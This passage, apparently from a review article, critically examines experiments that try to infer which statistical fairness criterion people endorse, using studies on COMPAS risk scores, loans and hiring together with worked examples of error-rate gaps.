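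3. **The trade-off.** It gives one group predictions made by coin toss, varies the other group's error rates, and searches for the value of λ that fits the choices.

In the second stage, participants are in effect answering whether it would be better to harm more people in A so that both groups are harmed equally. Someone might want the gap closed only by treating B better, and so answer "no" every time. The algorithm would record that person as giving the gap little or no weight.

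### How many questions, and how accurate

The number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of unknown weights and to the logarithm of the precision, so each doubling of precision adds only a fixed number of comparisons. Even so, Hiranandani and colleagues' formula gives roughly 550 comparisons for two groups and a yes-or-no prediction, at the precision they used in simulations.

Their guarantee allows for some mistakes. It assumes that a respondent always answers correctly when the costs of the two tools differ by more than some amount e, and may answer wrongly when they are closer. The error in the recovered b's is then at most a constant multiple of

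t + √(e/ρ),

where t is the tolerance of the search and ρ is the size of the region of error rates that the algorithm asks about. More questions shrink t but leave the other term alone. If e is 0.01 and ρ is 0.2, the value in the simulations, that term is 0.22 before multiplying by the constant, which the theorem does not specify. For comparison, the b's themselves lie between 0 and 1.

The region is a circle centred on the error rates of a coin toss. With ρ = 0.2, the error rates that vary all lie between 30 and 70 percent. Respondents would therefore judge very poor tools, some of which flag everyone in one group, and the algorithm would use the assumed formula to extrapolate from their judgments to tools that a court might buy.

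*Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to people who mind large gaps disproportionately. In its formula, the penalty depends on squared gaps, so a gap of 20 points counts four times as much as a gap of 10. Over a small enough range of rates, this curved function is nearly a straight line, so the algorithm runs the linear procedure in several small regions and combines the results. The regions have to be small enough for the straight line to fit well, but large enough for respondents to tell the tools apart reliably. With e = 0.01, the noise term is at best 0.45, again leaving out an unspecified constant.

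This version needed an average of 332 comparisons with two groups and 2,739 with five. Hiranandani and colleagues proved that no procedure can learn preferences this general with substantially fewer comparisons, because each answer provides at most one bit of information. Fewer comparisons are needed if the researcher assumes more about the preferences, for example that the two gaps never interact.

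The simulated respondents in both papers had preferences of the assumed form, so the close recovery of their weights tests the algorithm but provides little evidence about people. Few people would answer 332 such questions. Both papers suggest that the respondent could be a group of experts or a website's whole user population, with the company running experiments to see which classifier gets more engagement. But a majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, in which case no formula that scores classifiers can fit the group's preferences, and engagement with a website is weak evidence of what its users consider fair.

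### What the guarantee assumes

The result holds only if the true preference has the assumed form. Of the five criteria in the COMPAS table, the 2020 formula can represent only false positive rate parity and false negative rate parity, alone or together. It can't represent predictive parity, which compares ratios. Hiranandani and colleagues leave ratios to future work, and Hiranandani's thesis covers them only for classifiers without groups. The formula can't represent demographic parity either, because the tool with equal error rates still flags 64 people in A and 52 in B. The quadratic formula can represent demographic parity if base rates are equal, but then the criteria no longer have to conflict.

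The procedure would give wrong results for a supporter of predictive parity, starting at the first stage. That stage relies on fairness not affecting the comparison when both groups have the same error rates. But when base rates differ, the same error rates produce different PPVs. If the respondent knows the base rates, her choices reflect a concern about fairness, and the algorithm records it as a dislike of one kind of error. It then returns a complete set of weights with no sign that anything is wrong. Extra comparisons like the 15 that Ali and colleagues used could expose the poor fit, although they wouldn't show which criterion she holds.

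Hiranandani and colleagues also assume that only rates matter when someone chooses between two classifiers, and they acknowledge that this may discard individual fairness. Someone who dislikes a tool because it penalises people for their parents' convictions cannot express that objection through the method.

Finally, mistakes must be limited to close comparisons. A respondent who confuses the false positive rate with the false discovery rate, as professional writers have done, will make large and consistent mistakes. The search discards half of the remaining range at each step, so one such mistake early in the search can eliminate the true value.

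### Conditions for identification

A list of individuals that shows each person's group, prediction and outcome contains the same information as a set of rates. If the list leaves out outcomes, a viewer can check only demographic parity, and if it leaves out groups, a viewer can't check any of the criteria. In principle, a few judgments of complete lists can therefore identify which criterion a person endorses.

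In a hypothetical example, five defendants belong to group A and five to group B. Three in A and one in B would reoffend. Six algorithms make predictions about all ten.

| Algorithm | Flags in A | Flags in B | Flagging rate gap | False positive rate gap | False negative rate gap | PPV gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 right | 1 right | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 right | 1 right, 1 wrong | 0 | 25 | 33 | 50 |
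| 3 | 3 right, 1 wrong | 1 right, 2 wrong | 20 | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| 4 | 1 right, 1 wrong | 1 right, 1 wrong | 0 | 25 | 67 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 right | 1 right | 0 | 0 | 67 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 right, 1 wrong | 1 right | 60 | 50 | 0 | 25 |

A researcher asks people which algorithm in each of three pairs is more discriminatory: 1 or 2, 3 or 4, and 5 or 6. If people always name the algorithm with the larger gap on the fairness criterion they endorse, supporters of demographic parity will answer 1, 3, 6; supporters of false positive rate parity will answer 2, 4, 6; supporters of false negative rate parity will answer 2, 4, 5; and supporters of predictive parity will answer 2, 3, 6. Each criterion produces a different pattern, so three error-free answers are enough to tell these four criteria apart. Srivastava and colleagues built their experiment on this principle, choosing each new pair based on the participant's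 earlier answers.

But the patterns identify a criterion only if the response model is right. Suppose a participant names whichever algorithm makes more mistakes. They would name algorithm 2 rather than 1 (two mistakes versus none), 4 rather than 3 (four versus three), and 5 rather than 6 (two versus one). A supporter of false negative rate parity would give the same answers, but this participant hasn't looked at the groups at all. Comparing algorithms 3 and 5 would distinguish the two, since algorithm 3 makes more mistakes but has no gap in false negative rates. However, a researcher who hadn't considered that people might count mistakes would have no reason to include that pair.

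The make-up of the groups matters for a similar reason. Many people may compare the number of wrong flags in each group rather than the rate. In the example, A has two harmless people and B has four. Algorithm 3 wrongly flags one person in A and two in B, which is half of the harmless people in each group. Algorithm 4 wrongly flags one person in each group, which is half of the harmless people in A but a quarter of those in B. If both groups always had the same number of harmless people, comparing numbers and comparing rates would lead to the same answers in every display. The researcher therefore has to vary how many people of each kind are in each group. Even in this example, someone who compares numbers of wrong flags answers 2, 3, 6 and looks like a supporter of predictive parity.

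Identifying a person's criterion, then, requires visible groups and outcomes, groups whose make-up varies enough to distinguish the candidate criteria, and a correct response model. It also requires the person's true view to be among the candidates. Otherwise the analysis will usually still select whichever candidate best fits the answers. A longer list reduces this risk but cannot remove it, because Smola and Smola's theorem applies to every finite list, and the omitted criterion might be the one a participant cares about.

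### Identical statistics with different causes

Some views of fairness don't match any statistical criterion, so adding more criteria to the list would never help. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations that many people would judge differently, even though a lender's scores have exactly the same statistics in both.

Both situations have two equally large groups, coded G = +1 and G = −1. In the first group 88 percent of people will repay a loan, and in the second 12 percent. In one situation, the lender sees each applicant's financial record. In both groups, the record varies randomly around +1 for people who will repay and around −1 for those who will not. Because the groups repay at such different rates, the most accurate score is the record plus G. Two applicants with records of 0 can then get scores of +1 and −1 only because their groups differ. Hardt and colleagues say this seems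 like profiling.

In the other situation, the lender sees each applicant's wealth, W. The chance of repaying is 1/(1 + e^(−2W)) in both groups, but one group is richer than the other. The most accurate score is W, so the lender can ignore group membership.

The statistics match because of how wealth is distributed. When the score is the record plus G, people who will repay have scores centred on G + 1 and the rest on G − 1. Hardt and colleagues gave wealth the same two clusters in the same proportions. A person with score s has the same chance of repaying in both situations, 1/(1 + e^(−2s)). Each group's rates are therefore the same in both situations at every cut-off, and every criterion in this debate is satisfied in both or in neither. Both scores satisfy sufficiency, the looser form of calibration, and violate equalised odds.

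The best scores that do satisfy equalised odds also have identical statistics. When the lender sees financial records, it can satisfy equalised odds by using the record without G. When it sees wealth, it has to use W − G, which deliberately favours applicants from the poorer group over equally wealthy applicants from the richer one.

A respondent might object to scoring people by group but accept lending according to wealth. She would reject the more accurate score when it uses group membership and prefer it when it uses wealth. A researcher who recorded only the rates would see her make opposite choices between statistically identical options. Her choices could be read as support for equalised odds in one case and sufficiency in the other, or as inconsistency. Her view is consistent, but it is about causes, so no function of the rates can express it. Metric elicitation assumes that there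 are no respondents like her.

People seem to consider more than the rates. Participants in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), for instance, took into account differences between the groups and how much data was available.

Listing the applicants' features would not be enough to detect such a view. Hardt and colleagues point out that wealth could equal the record plus G, and the same dataset of all three would then fit either causal story. Respondents would have to infer the causes from the words "wealth" and "financial record", and different people may infer different ones. A researcher can instead state the causes and vary them while keeping the rates the same. If a person's verdict changes, no criterion based on rates alone describes their view.

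## Experiments on judgments of one or two people

In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020) assume that people often cannot say what they think fairness is but can recognise an unfair case. Their example is a tweet by the tennis player James Blake, written after an umpire penalised Serena Williams for a verbal exchange at the 2018 US Open. Blake said that he had said worse and not been penalised. He was comparing two people, which didn't require a theory of fair umpiring. Jung and colleagues wanted people to express their own ideas of fairness instead of voting on existing criteria, so they asked about pairs of people.

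### From answers about pairs to a classifier

Each of 43 undergraduates saw 50 random pairs of defendants from ProPublica's COMPAS data and said whether a tool should treat the two defendants in each pair equally. One pair consisted of a white man of 25 with six prior offences and a Black man of 29 with ten, both facing felony charges. The screen listed each defendant's sex, age, race, juvenile record, prior offences and type of charge, but not whether they later reoffended. The students got no guidance about fairness, so one could ignore race while another could discount the records of Black defendants because of overpolicing.

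Every answer of "equally" became a constraint on a classifier. The classifier could make some decisions at random, so each defendant had a probability of getting a high-risk label. For each pair that a student wanted treated equally, the constraint was

|P(first defendant labelled high risk) − P(second defendant labelled high risk)| ≤ γ.

The tolerance γ sets how strictly the classifier must follow the student's judgments. If γ is 0, both defendants must have the same probability. If γ is 0.3, probabilities of 70 and 40 percent are acceptable, and if γ is 1, the constraint has no effect. For each student, an algorithm searched for the classifier that made the fewest errors while meeting all of that student's constraints. It repeatedly raised the penalty on pairs that the current classifier treated too differently and fitted a new classifier. It then mixed the classifiers it had fitted. The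 researchers varied γ themselves and did not ask the students how much difference they would tolerate.

Without constraints, the best classifier was wrong about 32 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing. With students' constraints added, error rates varied widely between these limits. Some students' constraints were so hard to satisfy that the algorithm could do no better than mix the best classifier with random predictions. Other students' constraints allowed much more equal treatment with a few extra errors. Error rates tended to be higher for students who asked for more constraints (a correlation of 0.69 at γ = 0.3), but even among students with about 16 constraints, they differed by nearly 8 percentage points. Constraints on pairs in which only one defendant reoffended should be the ones that add errors, yet the number of such pairs predicted the error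 rate less well (a correlation of 0.49) than the total number of constraints did.

Together the students produced 1,432 constraints, about 33 each. Jung and colleagues pooled these, set γ to 0, and limited only the average violation, so the algorithm could break some constraints and keep others. The resulting classifier could match the unconstrained error rate with an average violation of about 25 percent. They take this to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints cause all the conflict with accuracy. That is exactly right if the classifier gives everyone a firm label, because the two people in each pair then get either the same label or opposite labels. If it gives people intermediate probabilities, the same average could come from smaller differences spread over more pairs.

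The students' answers probably reduced accuracy so much because the classifiers were linear, meaning that they applied the same weights to everyone's features. A student who judged 50 pairs saw at most 100 of the 5,829 defendants, but changing the weights to equalise one pair's predictions also changes the predictions for thousands of people the student never saw. The errors therefore depend on the researchers' choice of a simple model as well as on the students' views.

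### Why the false positive gap shrank

Jung and colleagues also compared the students' constraints with a group criterion. For each student and each pair of racial groups, they calculated the gap in false positive rates at eleven values of γ and correlated it with γ. On average, the gap between Black and white defendants was smaller when the constraints were enforced more strictly. The correlation was much weaker for other pairs.

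Strict enforcement can shrink the gap whatever the student thinks about groups, so this result need not show support for false positive rate parity. Suppose the original tool from the example with 100 defendants in each group flags one member of a constrained pair and clears the other, and the court can meet the constraint only by replacing some of the tool's decisions with coin tosses. To bring the difference within the pair down to γ, the court must replace a share 1 − γ of all decisions. The groups' rates then change as follows, with gaps in percentage points.

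| γ | Flagging rate gap | False positive rate gap | False negative rate gap | PPV gap | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 32 | 28.6 | 0 | 0 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 14.3 | 0 | 21 | 64.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 50% |

The false positive gap is perfectly correlated with γ, but so is the flagging gap, so the same result could be read as support for demographic parity. The PPV gap moves in the opposite direction because random predictions flag people regardless of risk and the groups have different base rates. A student who chose pairs at random could produce this table. Some students' constraints did force the algorithm to mix in random predictions, so part of the correlation probably comes from that mixing rather than from the students' views on fairness. Repeating the analysis with randomly chosen pairs would show how much.

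The students also could not apply false positive rate parity, because they saw neither outcomes nor group rates. A student who thought that criminal record should matter more than race might have chosen the same pairs as a supporter of any group criterion. The weak correlations for other racial groups are also hard to interpret. The students may have cared less about those groups, but the data include few Asian or Native American defendants, so the error rates for these defendants are unreliable.

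Jung and colleagues call their findings preliminary and note that the students were not people whom COMPAS affects. Their framework also lets a designer impose a group criterion alongside the constraints from pairs, which makes sense only if the pairs do not already determine that criterion.

### Dividing a loan between two people

Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, asked people about principles for comparing individuals. Participants read about two applicants who each wanted a $50,000 loan when the loan officer had only $50,000 to lend. They rated the fairness of three decisions from 1 to 9: giving all the money to the applicant with the higher repayment rate, splitting it equally, or splitting it in proportion to the repayment rates. With rates of 70 and 40 percent, the proportional split gives the applicants about $31,800 and $18,200.

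In the first experiment, 200 American online workers each saw one of four pairs of repayment rates (55 and 50 percent, 70 and 40, 90 and 10, or 100 and 20) and were told nothing about the applicants' race. They rated the proportional split fairer than the equal split for every pair of rates. They also rated it fairer than giving everything to the applicant with the higher repayment rate when the rates were 55 and 50 percent or 70 and 40 percent, but those two ratings did not differ significantly for the two pairs with wider gaps.

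A second experiment, with 1,800 people, also told participants that one applicant was Black and the other white. The proportional split again did best, except that it had no consistent advantage over the equal split at 55 and 50 percent. At the two widest gaps between applicants, participants rated giving everything to the better applicant as fairer than an equal split if that applicant was Black, but not if he was white. Saxena and colleagues interpret this as some support for affirmative action. However, they rely on the difference being significant when the better applicant was Black and not significant when he was white, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether race changed the ratings.

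Saxena and colleagues conclude that people favour "calibrated fairness", their name for the principle behind the proportional split. (It is unrelated to calibrated risk scores.) They also considered two other principles: treating similar people similarly, and never favouring a worse applicant over a better one. But the proportional split is compatible with both of these too, given a suitable measure of similarity. To tell the principles apart, the researchers assumed that someone who holds a principle finds every decision it allows about equally fair. Yet someone could believe that the worse applicant must never get more and still think it harsh to give him nothing. That person would rate the proportional split highest without believing that fairness requires it. The researchers acknowledge that they tested the outcomes the definitions allow, "not the definitions themselves".

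The answers don't show which group rates people would accept. Suppose a lender handles 100 pairs, each with one white and one Black applicant whose repayment rates are 70 and 40 percent in some order, and always splits the money in proportion to those rates. If the white applicant has the higher rate in every pair, white applicants get 64 percent of the money. If the Black applicant has the higher rate in half of the pairs, each group gets 50 percent. Someone could approve of all 100 splits in both situations and still object to the total in the first. The experiment also provides no evidence about error rates, since nobody received a yes-or-no prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

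### The same decision for different reasons

*When Is Discrimination Unfair?* (Kuhn and Osaki, 2022) varies the reasons for a decision while keeping the decision the same. An employer chooses between a Black and a white applicant of equal quality and rejects one because of race. In some vignettes he dislikes dealing with people of that race, and in others his customers do. In the rest he relies on statistics about how well each group performs, which come from either a neighbour's hearsay or a large network of local businesses. Each of 642 American respondents rated four vignettes on a seven-point scale.

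On average, respondents rated the employer no differently for acting on someone's dislike than for acting on statistics. They rated him 0.93 points lower, however, when he indulged his own dislike or trusted hearsay than when he deferred to his customers or used reliable figures. They also rated discrimination against Black applicants about half a point lower than discrimination against white applicants. This second difference came from moderates and liberals. Conservatives rated discrimination against either group slightly more fair than unfair.

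Every vignette ends with the same rejection, so a criterion based on rates could not explain why the excuse mattered. Kuhn and Osaki suggest that about half of their respondents, including all the conservatives, value an employer's right to decide, and that the other half object more when the disadvantaged group loses out. They devised this division after seeing the data. Neither concern is a group fairness criterion. Someone who wants to help the disadvantaged group might favour equal hiring rates, equal error rates or a preference for Black applicants. Respondents also never learned how many people of each race the employer had hired.

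Two-thirds of the respondents saw the victim's race change halfway through. Among moderates and liberals, ratings after the change depended on which race they had judged first. Kuhn and Osaki think that these respondents also wanted to apply the same rule to both races, but noticed that this conflicted with their concern for the disadvantaged only when they saw a victim of the other race. On that assumption, they estimate that respondents gave the two concerns about equal weight. If they are right, the first ratings reflected only part of what these people believed, and judging one more case revealed the rest.

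### Fitting a criterion to answers about desert

In *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-dependent Mathematical Formulations of Fairness*, Yaghini, Heidari and Krause (2019) derive a group criterion from judgments of pairs of people. They use equality of opportunity, the idea from economics that equally deserving people should have the same prospects, whatever their circumstances. To apply it, someone must decide what makes people deserving, which circumstances should not matter, and how a decision benefits people. Different answers yield different criteria. For example, the result is equalised odds if only a defendant's future behaviour determines what he deserves, the circumstance is race, and the benefit is the prediction.

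The researchers put 55 questions to each of 99 online workers. Five asked whether it was ethically acceptable for a feature, such as race or prior convictions, to affect a defendant's treatment. Another 25 showed two defendants, including whether each had reoffended, and asked who deserved more leniency. The last 25 also showed the tool's predictions and asked who would benefit more. For each participant, the researchers then estimated how much every feature counted. In their response model, the chance of choosing the first defendant as more deserving is

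Φ(w · (x₁ − x₂)),

where x₁ and x₂ list the two defendants' features and outcomes, w lists the participant's weights, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If the weighted features are equal, the chance is 50 percent.

On average, participants counted a felony charge against a defendant (−0.46) slightly more than actually reoffending (−0.41). So they seemed to base desert on more than the outcome, which is all that equalised odds considers in this framework. Yaghini and colleagues report that the fitted weights explained the answers about desert far better than equalised odds did, with average log-likelihoods of −7.3 and −27.17 respectively (closer to zero is better).

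That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fitted model has several adjustable weights and includes equalised odds as a special case, so it was bound to fit the same answers at least as well. Guessing on 25 questions would score about −17.3 in natural logarithms. A model with an adjustable weight on reoffending could always match that score by setting the weight to zero, so the researchers seem to have fixed the weight in advance at a value that fitted the answers badly.

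The questions about what people deserve do not cover error rates. A participant may think that a shoplifter deserves more leniency than an armed robber even if both will reoffend, and also want a prediction tool to make mistakes equally often for each race. Yaghini and colleagues assume that participants accept equality of opportunity and use their answers to define its terms, but the participants never said whether they accepted the resulting group criterion.

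### Can people recognise fairness without stating it?

Jung and colleagues' experiment could not have refuted their premise. They treated each student's answers as correct by definition and did not require them to be consistent, so no answer could count as a failure to recognise fairness. They also did not ask the students to state a principle, which might have shown whether the students could do so.

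The best support for the premise comes from Ali and colleagues, whose participants' choices seemed to reveal a weight they could not state. But the participants were comparing whole cancer tests, and they were unable to state a number, which is different from being unable to state a principle.

Most of Yaghini and colleagues' participants said that race and gender should not affect a defendant's treatment. Yet when they judged pairs, participants on average thought non-white defendants and women somewhat more deserving of leniency (weights of 0.11 for being non-white and −0.19 for being male). These judgments may reflect views that people could not or would not put into words, or they may be slips that people would correct if someone pointed them out. It is also possible that each person was consistent, because a minority who considered race could pull the average weight away from zero even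 if the majority rejected it as a factor. Liberals gave race an average weight of 0.16, and conservatives 0.01.

Kuhn and Osaki's explanation of their results counts against treating judgments about cases as more authoritative than principles. If respondents revised their verdicts to keep them consistent across races, they were using a principle to correct their reactions to cases. Case judgments may plausibly be more authoritative for people who have never thought about prediction tools, but it doesn't follow that these people's first verdicts reflect a settled view.

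### Learning who is similar to whom

Other researchers use judgments about pairs to find the measure of similarity that individual fairness requires. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, assumes an unbiased human judge who knows how similar any two people are for a given task. The judge finds it hard to express this as a number but easy to say whether person a is more like b or like c. The method therefore relies mainly on easy questions:

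1. Choose one person, r, as a reference point.
2. Sort everyone else by similarity to r, using questions of the form "Is r more like x or y?"
3. Ask for the numerical distance from r to a few people in the sorted list, and fill in the rest by approximation.
4. Estimate the distance between any x and y as the difference between their distances from r.

If person x is 0.2 from a reference person r and person y is 0.7 from r, then x and y must be at least 0.5 apart. This estimate can be too low, since it puts the distance between two people equally far from r at zero even if they differ greatly. Using several reference people reduces this problem. An underestimate is safer than an overestimate because individual fairness limits how differently a classifier may treat two people, and a smaller distance makes that limit stricter. Sorting 1,000 people takes on the order of 10,000 easy questions,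 but the number of hard questions grows much more slowly with the number of people.

Ilvento proves that this works for a judge who is consistent and never changes her mind, and extends the result to one who makes small errors. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) uses the same kind of question but assumes that answers are partly random, with mistakes more likely when the two distances are similar. Neither method is meant to reveal a group criterion. Ilvento states that the goal is similarity judgments that fair-minded people would accept, whatever the group statistics are.

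Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019) reported group statistics in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*. They built a network linking equally deserving people, then transformed the data so that linked people ended up close together and a classifier tended to treat them alike. On the COMPAS data, this produced nearly equal flagging rates and nearly equal error rates for Black defendants and others. The paper credits human judgments for much of the method's success on group fairness.

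But Lahoti and colleagues based the links in the COMPAS network on Northpointe's risk scores, not on people's answers about pairs. They thought that human judges could not compare defendants across races without bias, so they ranked each group separately by score and linked people with the same relative position. The riskiest tenth of Black defendants, for example, counted as similar to the riskiest tenth of everyone else. A tool that treats corresponding tenths alike will satisfy demographic parity. In their data, 55 percent of Black defendants and 41 percent of others reoffended, and they acknowledge that their links do not account for differences in true risk. The near-equal flagging rates result largely from how they built the network and are little evidence of what anyone thinks is fair.

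Links within groups have no such effect. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, notes that if people compare only members of the same community, a tool can give everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in another a score of 1 without breaking any constraint. Judgments of similarity can therefore lead to demographic parity or to the largest possible disparity, depending on which pairs the researcher includes. Shah calls the choice of a rule across communities a further normative decision. His framework also asks people how large a difference in scores they would accept between similar individuals. This fills one gap in Jung and colleagues' design, but it doesn't show how large a difference between groups people would accept.

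### Checking the result against what people say

Telukunta and Nadendla (2023) show in *Towards Inclusive Fairness Evaluation via Eliciting Disagreement Feedback from Non-Expert Stakeholders* that feedback on one decision at a time can also be used to evaluate a tool. Their respondents would only agree or disagree with each output. If someone agrees with 75 percent of a tool's high-risk labels in each group, the tool satisfies predictive parity for those labels, judged by that person's opinions. Accuracy parity can be calculated in a similar way. When there are more than two possible scores, error rates can't be calculated, because someone who rejects a score of 8 hasn't said which score would be right, so Telukunta and Nadendla derive bounds for them instead. Their calculation measures how a tool performs when a respondent's opinions replace the true outcomes, but the respondent might not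 care about any of the criteria.

The most direct check would be to infer a criterion from a person's verdicts on individual decisions, then explain the alternatives and ask the same person to choose. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (Telukunta, Nadendla and colleagues, 2025) comes closer than most to inferring a group criterion, but it uses ratings of a tool's predictions for lists of ten kidney patients. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) notes that studies in which people judge or relabel individual predictions reveal people's preferred criterion only indirectly, and that existing approaches limit people to criteria researchers have already defined.

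That restriction may matter a good deal. Participants in *I think this is fair* (2025) chose directly from eight criteria, and many picked counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. They described it as a way to treat people fairly as individuals. Broad group measures were relatively unpopular. If Jung and colleagues' students felt the same way, matching their answers to the nearest group criterion would have credited them with a view they would reject if someone explained it.

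## Experiments on small sets of individual decisions

Srivastava and colleagues' experiment is the most direct attempt to infer a group fairness criterion from individual outcomes. Its participants saw whole groups and outcomes, unlike Jung and colleagues' students. In each test, they saw the race, gender and true label (for example, whether the person reoffended) of ten people and chose which of two algorithms was more discriminatory. After at most 20 tests per person, the researchers calculated which criterion best matched the answers.

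They recruited 100 online workers for a scenario about predicting crime and another 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. Before the experiment, they registered two hypotheses. They expected most answers about crime to fit equal false positive or false negative rates, which the press had discussed in connection with COMPAS. They expected most answers about cancer to fit equal accuracy, because medical trials have relied so heavily on white men. Both hypotheses were wrong.

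### From answers to a criterion

The main experiment had four candidates: demographic parity, accuracy parity, predictive parity (in the form of equal false discovery rates) and false negative rate parity. False positive rate parity was not among them, although the first hypothesis mentioned it. The calculation gives each candidate a starting probability of 25 percent, then repeats these steps:

1. For each candidate and each algorithm on the screen, work out the relevant rate in every group, such as the share of people flagged. Then measure how unequal the rates are with the generalised entropy index, E = 1/(2N) × Σ[(b/μ)² − 1]. Here N is the number of groups, b is a group's rate, μ is the average of the groups' rates, and the sum runs over the groups. Equal rates give E = 0.
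2. Assume that a supporter of that candidate calls the first algorithm more discriminatory with probability e^E₁ / (e^E₁ + e^E₂). This is the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. The more unequal algorithm is the likelier answer, but not a certain one.
3. When the participant answers, multiply each candidate's probability by the chance that its supporters would have given that answer, and rescale the results so that they add up to 100 percent. This is Bayes' rule.
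4. Choose the next test from a pool of 9,262. The software looks for the test that should do most to concentrate the probability on one candidate. It measures concentration by the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0.25 when all four are equally likely and 1 when one is certain.

The last step matters because these tests take a long time to answer. In simulations, the researchers needed at least 600 randomly chosen tests to identify the criterion an artificial participant was following, but only about 20 with adaptive selection. The artificial participants answered exactly as the second step assumes, so the simulations show that the method is efficient if real people do too.

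For two groups with rates r and s, the index simplifies to ½ × ((r − s)/(r + s))². It depends on relative differences, so rates of 2 and 4 percent are as unequal as rates of 20 and 40 percent. The index reaches its maximum of 0.5 when only one rate is zero. A supporter comparing a perfectly equal algorithm with a maximally unequal one would therefore name the unequal one only 62 percent of the time. With four groups, the maximum is 1.5 and that percentage rises to 82.

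Srivastava and colleagues don't state whether their groups were the two races, the two genders or the four combinations of race and gender. They also don't explain how they handle a rate with an empty denominator. Four groups would have only two or three people each on average, so this must come up often. A group without reoffenders has no false negative rate, and a group in which the algorithm flags nobody has no false discovery rate. The rates used for demographic parity and accuracy parity are always defined, because every group has members. The treatment of missing rates could therefore affect how easily participants match the other two criteria. The researchers have published their code, so someone could check how it treats them.

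### A test with equal accuracy

In every test, the two algorithms had the same overall accuracy, so participants could not answer by naming the one that made more mistakes. This removes one of the confusions that a small display can produce.

A hypothetical test of this kind has two groups, A and B, with five people each. Three people in A and one in B will reoffend. Tool X flags two of the reoffenders in A, and it flags the reoffender and one person who will not reoffend in B. Tool Y flags the same two people in A and nobody in B. Each tool makes two mistakes.

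| Rate | Tool X (A / B) | Tool Y (A / B) | More discriminatory, by the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share flagged | 40% / 40% | 40% / 0% | Y |
| False positive rate | 0% / 25% | 0% / 0% | X |
| False negative rate | 33% / 0% | 33% / 100% | Y |
| PPV | 100% / 50% | 100% / undefined | No answer |
| Accuracy | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | Neither |

A participant who names Y may support demographic parity or false negative rate parity, while one who names X may support false positive rate parity. A supporter of accuracy parity has no reason to name either. A supporter of predictive parity can't compare the two, because Tool Y flags no one in B and so has no rate of correct flags there.

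The entropy index gives a different result for false negative rates. Tool X's rates of 33 and 0 percent have an index of 0.5, while Tool Y's rates of 33 and 100 percent have an index of 0.125. Under the researchers' response model, then, a supporter of false negative rate parity would probably name X, although the gap is twice as large for Y. The result also depends on the arbitrary choice to measure false negative rates rather than the shares of reoffenders caught, even though equal rates on one measure mean equal rates on the other. If the researchers had used the shares caught (67 and 100 percent for X, 67 and 0 percent for Y), the index would have been 0.02 for X and 0.5 for Y.

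This can lead to the wrong conclusion about a participant. Suppose the software treats predictive parity's missing rate as giving no guidance. A participant who names Y then raises the probability of demographic parity from 25 to 31 percent and lowers that of false negative rate parity from 25 to 20 percent. If she named Y because it missed the only reoffender in B, her answer lowered the probability of the criterion she was applying. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they could have made many other assumptions about how people respond, and call theirs one reasonable choice. They don't report how the matches would change under different assumptions.

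Tool Y's false positive rates are equal because both are zero, but the index is undefined for them because it divides by their average. Any software using the formula needs a special rule for such cases. A later run of the experiment included false positive rate parity as a candidate.

### Demographic parity fits most participants

The table shows the share of participants for whom one candidate reached a probability above 80 percent.

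| Scenario | Demographic parity | Accuracy parity | Predictive parity | False negative rate parity | None |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crime | 80% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 14% |
| Cancer | 73% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

(The published table labels the false negative column "FOP", for false omission rate parity, but that criterion wasn't a candidate in this run.)

The participants were younger and more liberal than Americans overall, but the result varied little between groups of participants. In the crime scenario, demographic parity fitted the answers of 80 percent of liberals and 74 percent of conservatives, and of nearly identical shares of women and men.

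The probability measures how well demographic parity fits a participant's answers relative to three alternatives. It can exceed 80 percent for someone whose answers fit demographic parity only moderately well and fit the others worse, so it shouldn't be read as the share of tests in which the participant gave the answer demographic parity requires. Srivastava and colleagues assumed that at least one of their candidates represents human judgment well.

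In the version with precomputed statistics, which made the rates easier to use, participants justified each choice with two menus, one for the characteristic at issue (race, gender or both) and one showing the algorithms' disparities on all four criteria. Demographic parity matched the choices of 17 of 20 participants in the crime scenario and 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario. The researchers describe this as a majority in this version too, but 9 of 20 is not a majority. It is also well below the 73 percent who matched demographic parity without the menus, and chance would produce such a difference only about 3 percent of the time. These figures are based on participants' choices between algorithms, but how often they picked each statistic from the menu would have been better evidence of what they endorsed.

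In an experiment reported in an appendix, Srivastava and colleagues replaced the candidate demographic parity with two others: false positive rate parity and false omission rate parity, the latter of which requires that the same share of cleared people in each group turn out to have the outcome. They reused the menus, with 50 participants in each scenario.

| Scenario | Accuracy parity | False positive rate parity | False negative rate parity | Predictive parity | False omission rate parity | None |
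| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crime | 0% | 32% | 18% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Cancer | 28% | 18% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 52% |

About half of the participants now matched none of the remaining criteria, which the researchers take as support for their original finding. This suggests that those criteria describe people's answers poorly. But removing the best-fitting criterion would leave many people unmatched regardless of why it fit their answers. Some participants may also have matched false positive rate parity only because their answers followed demographic parity, since an algorithm that flags more people in one group will often wrongly flag more of them.

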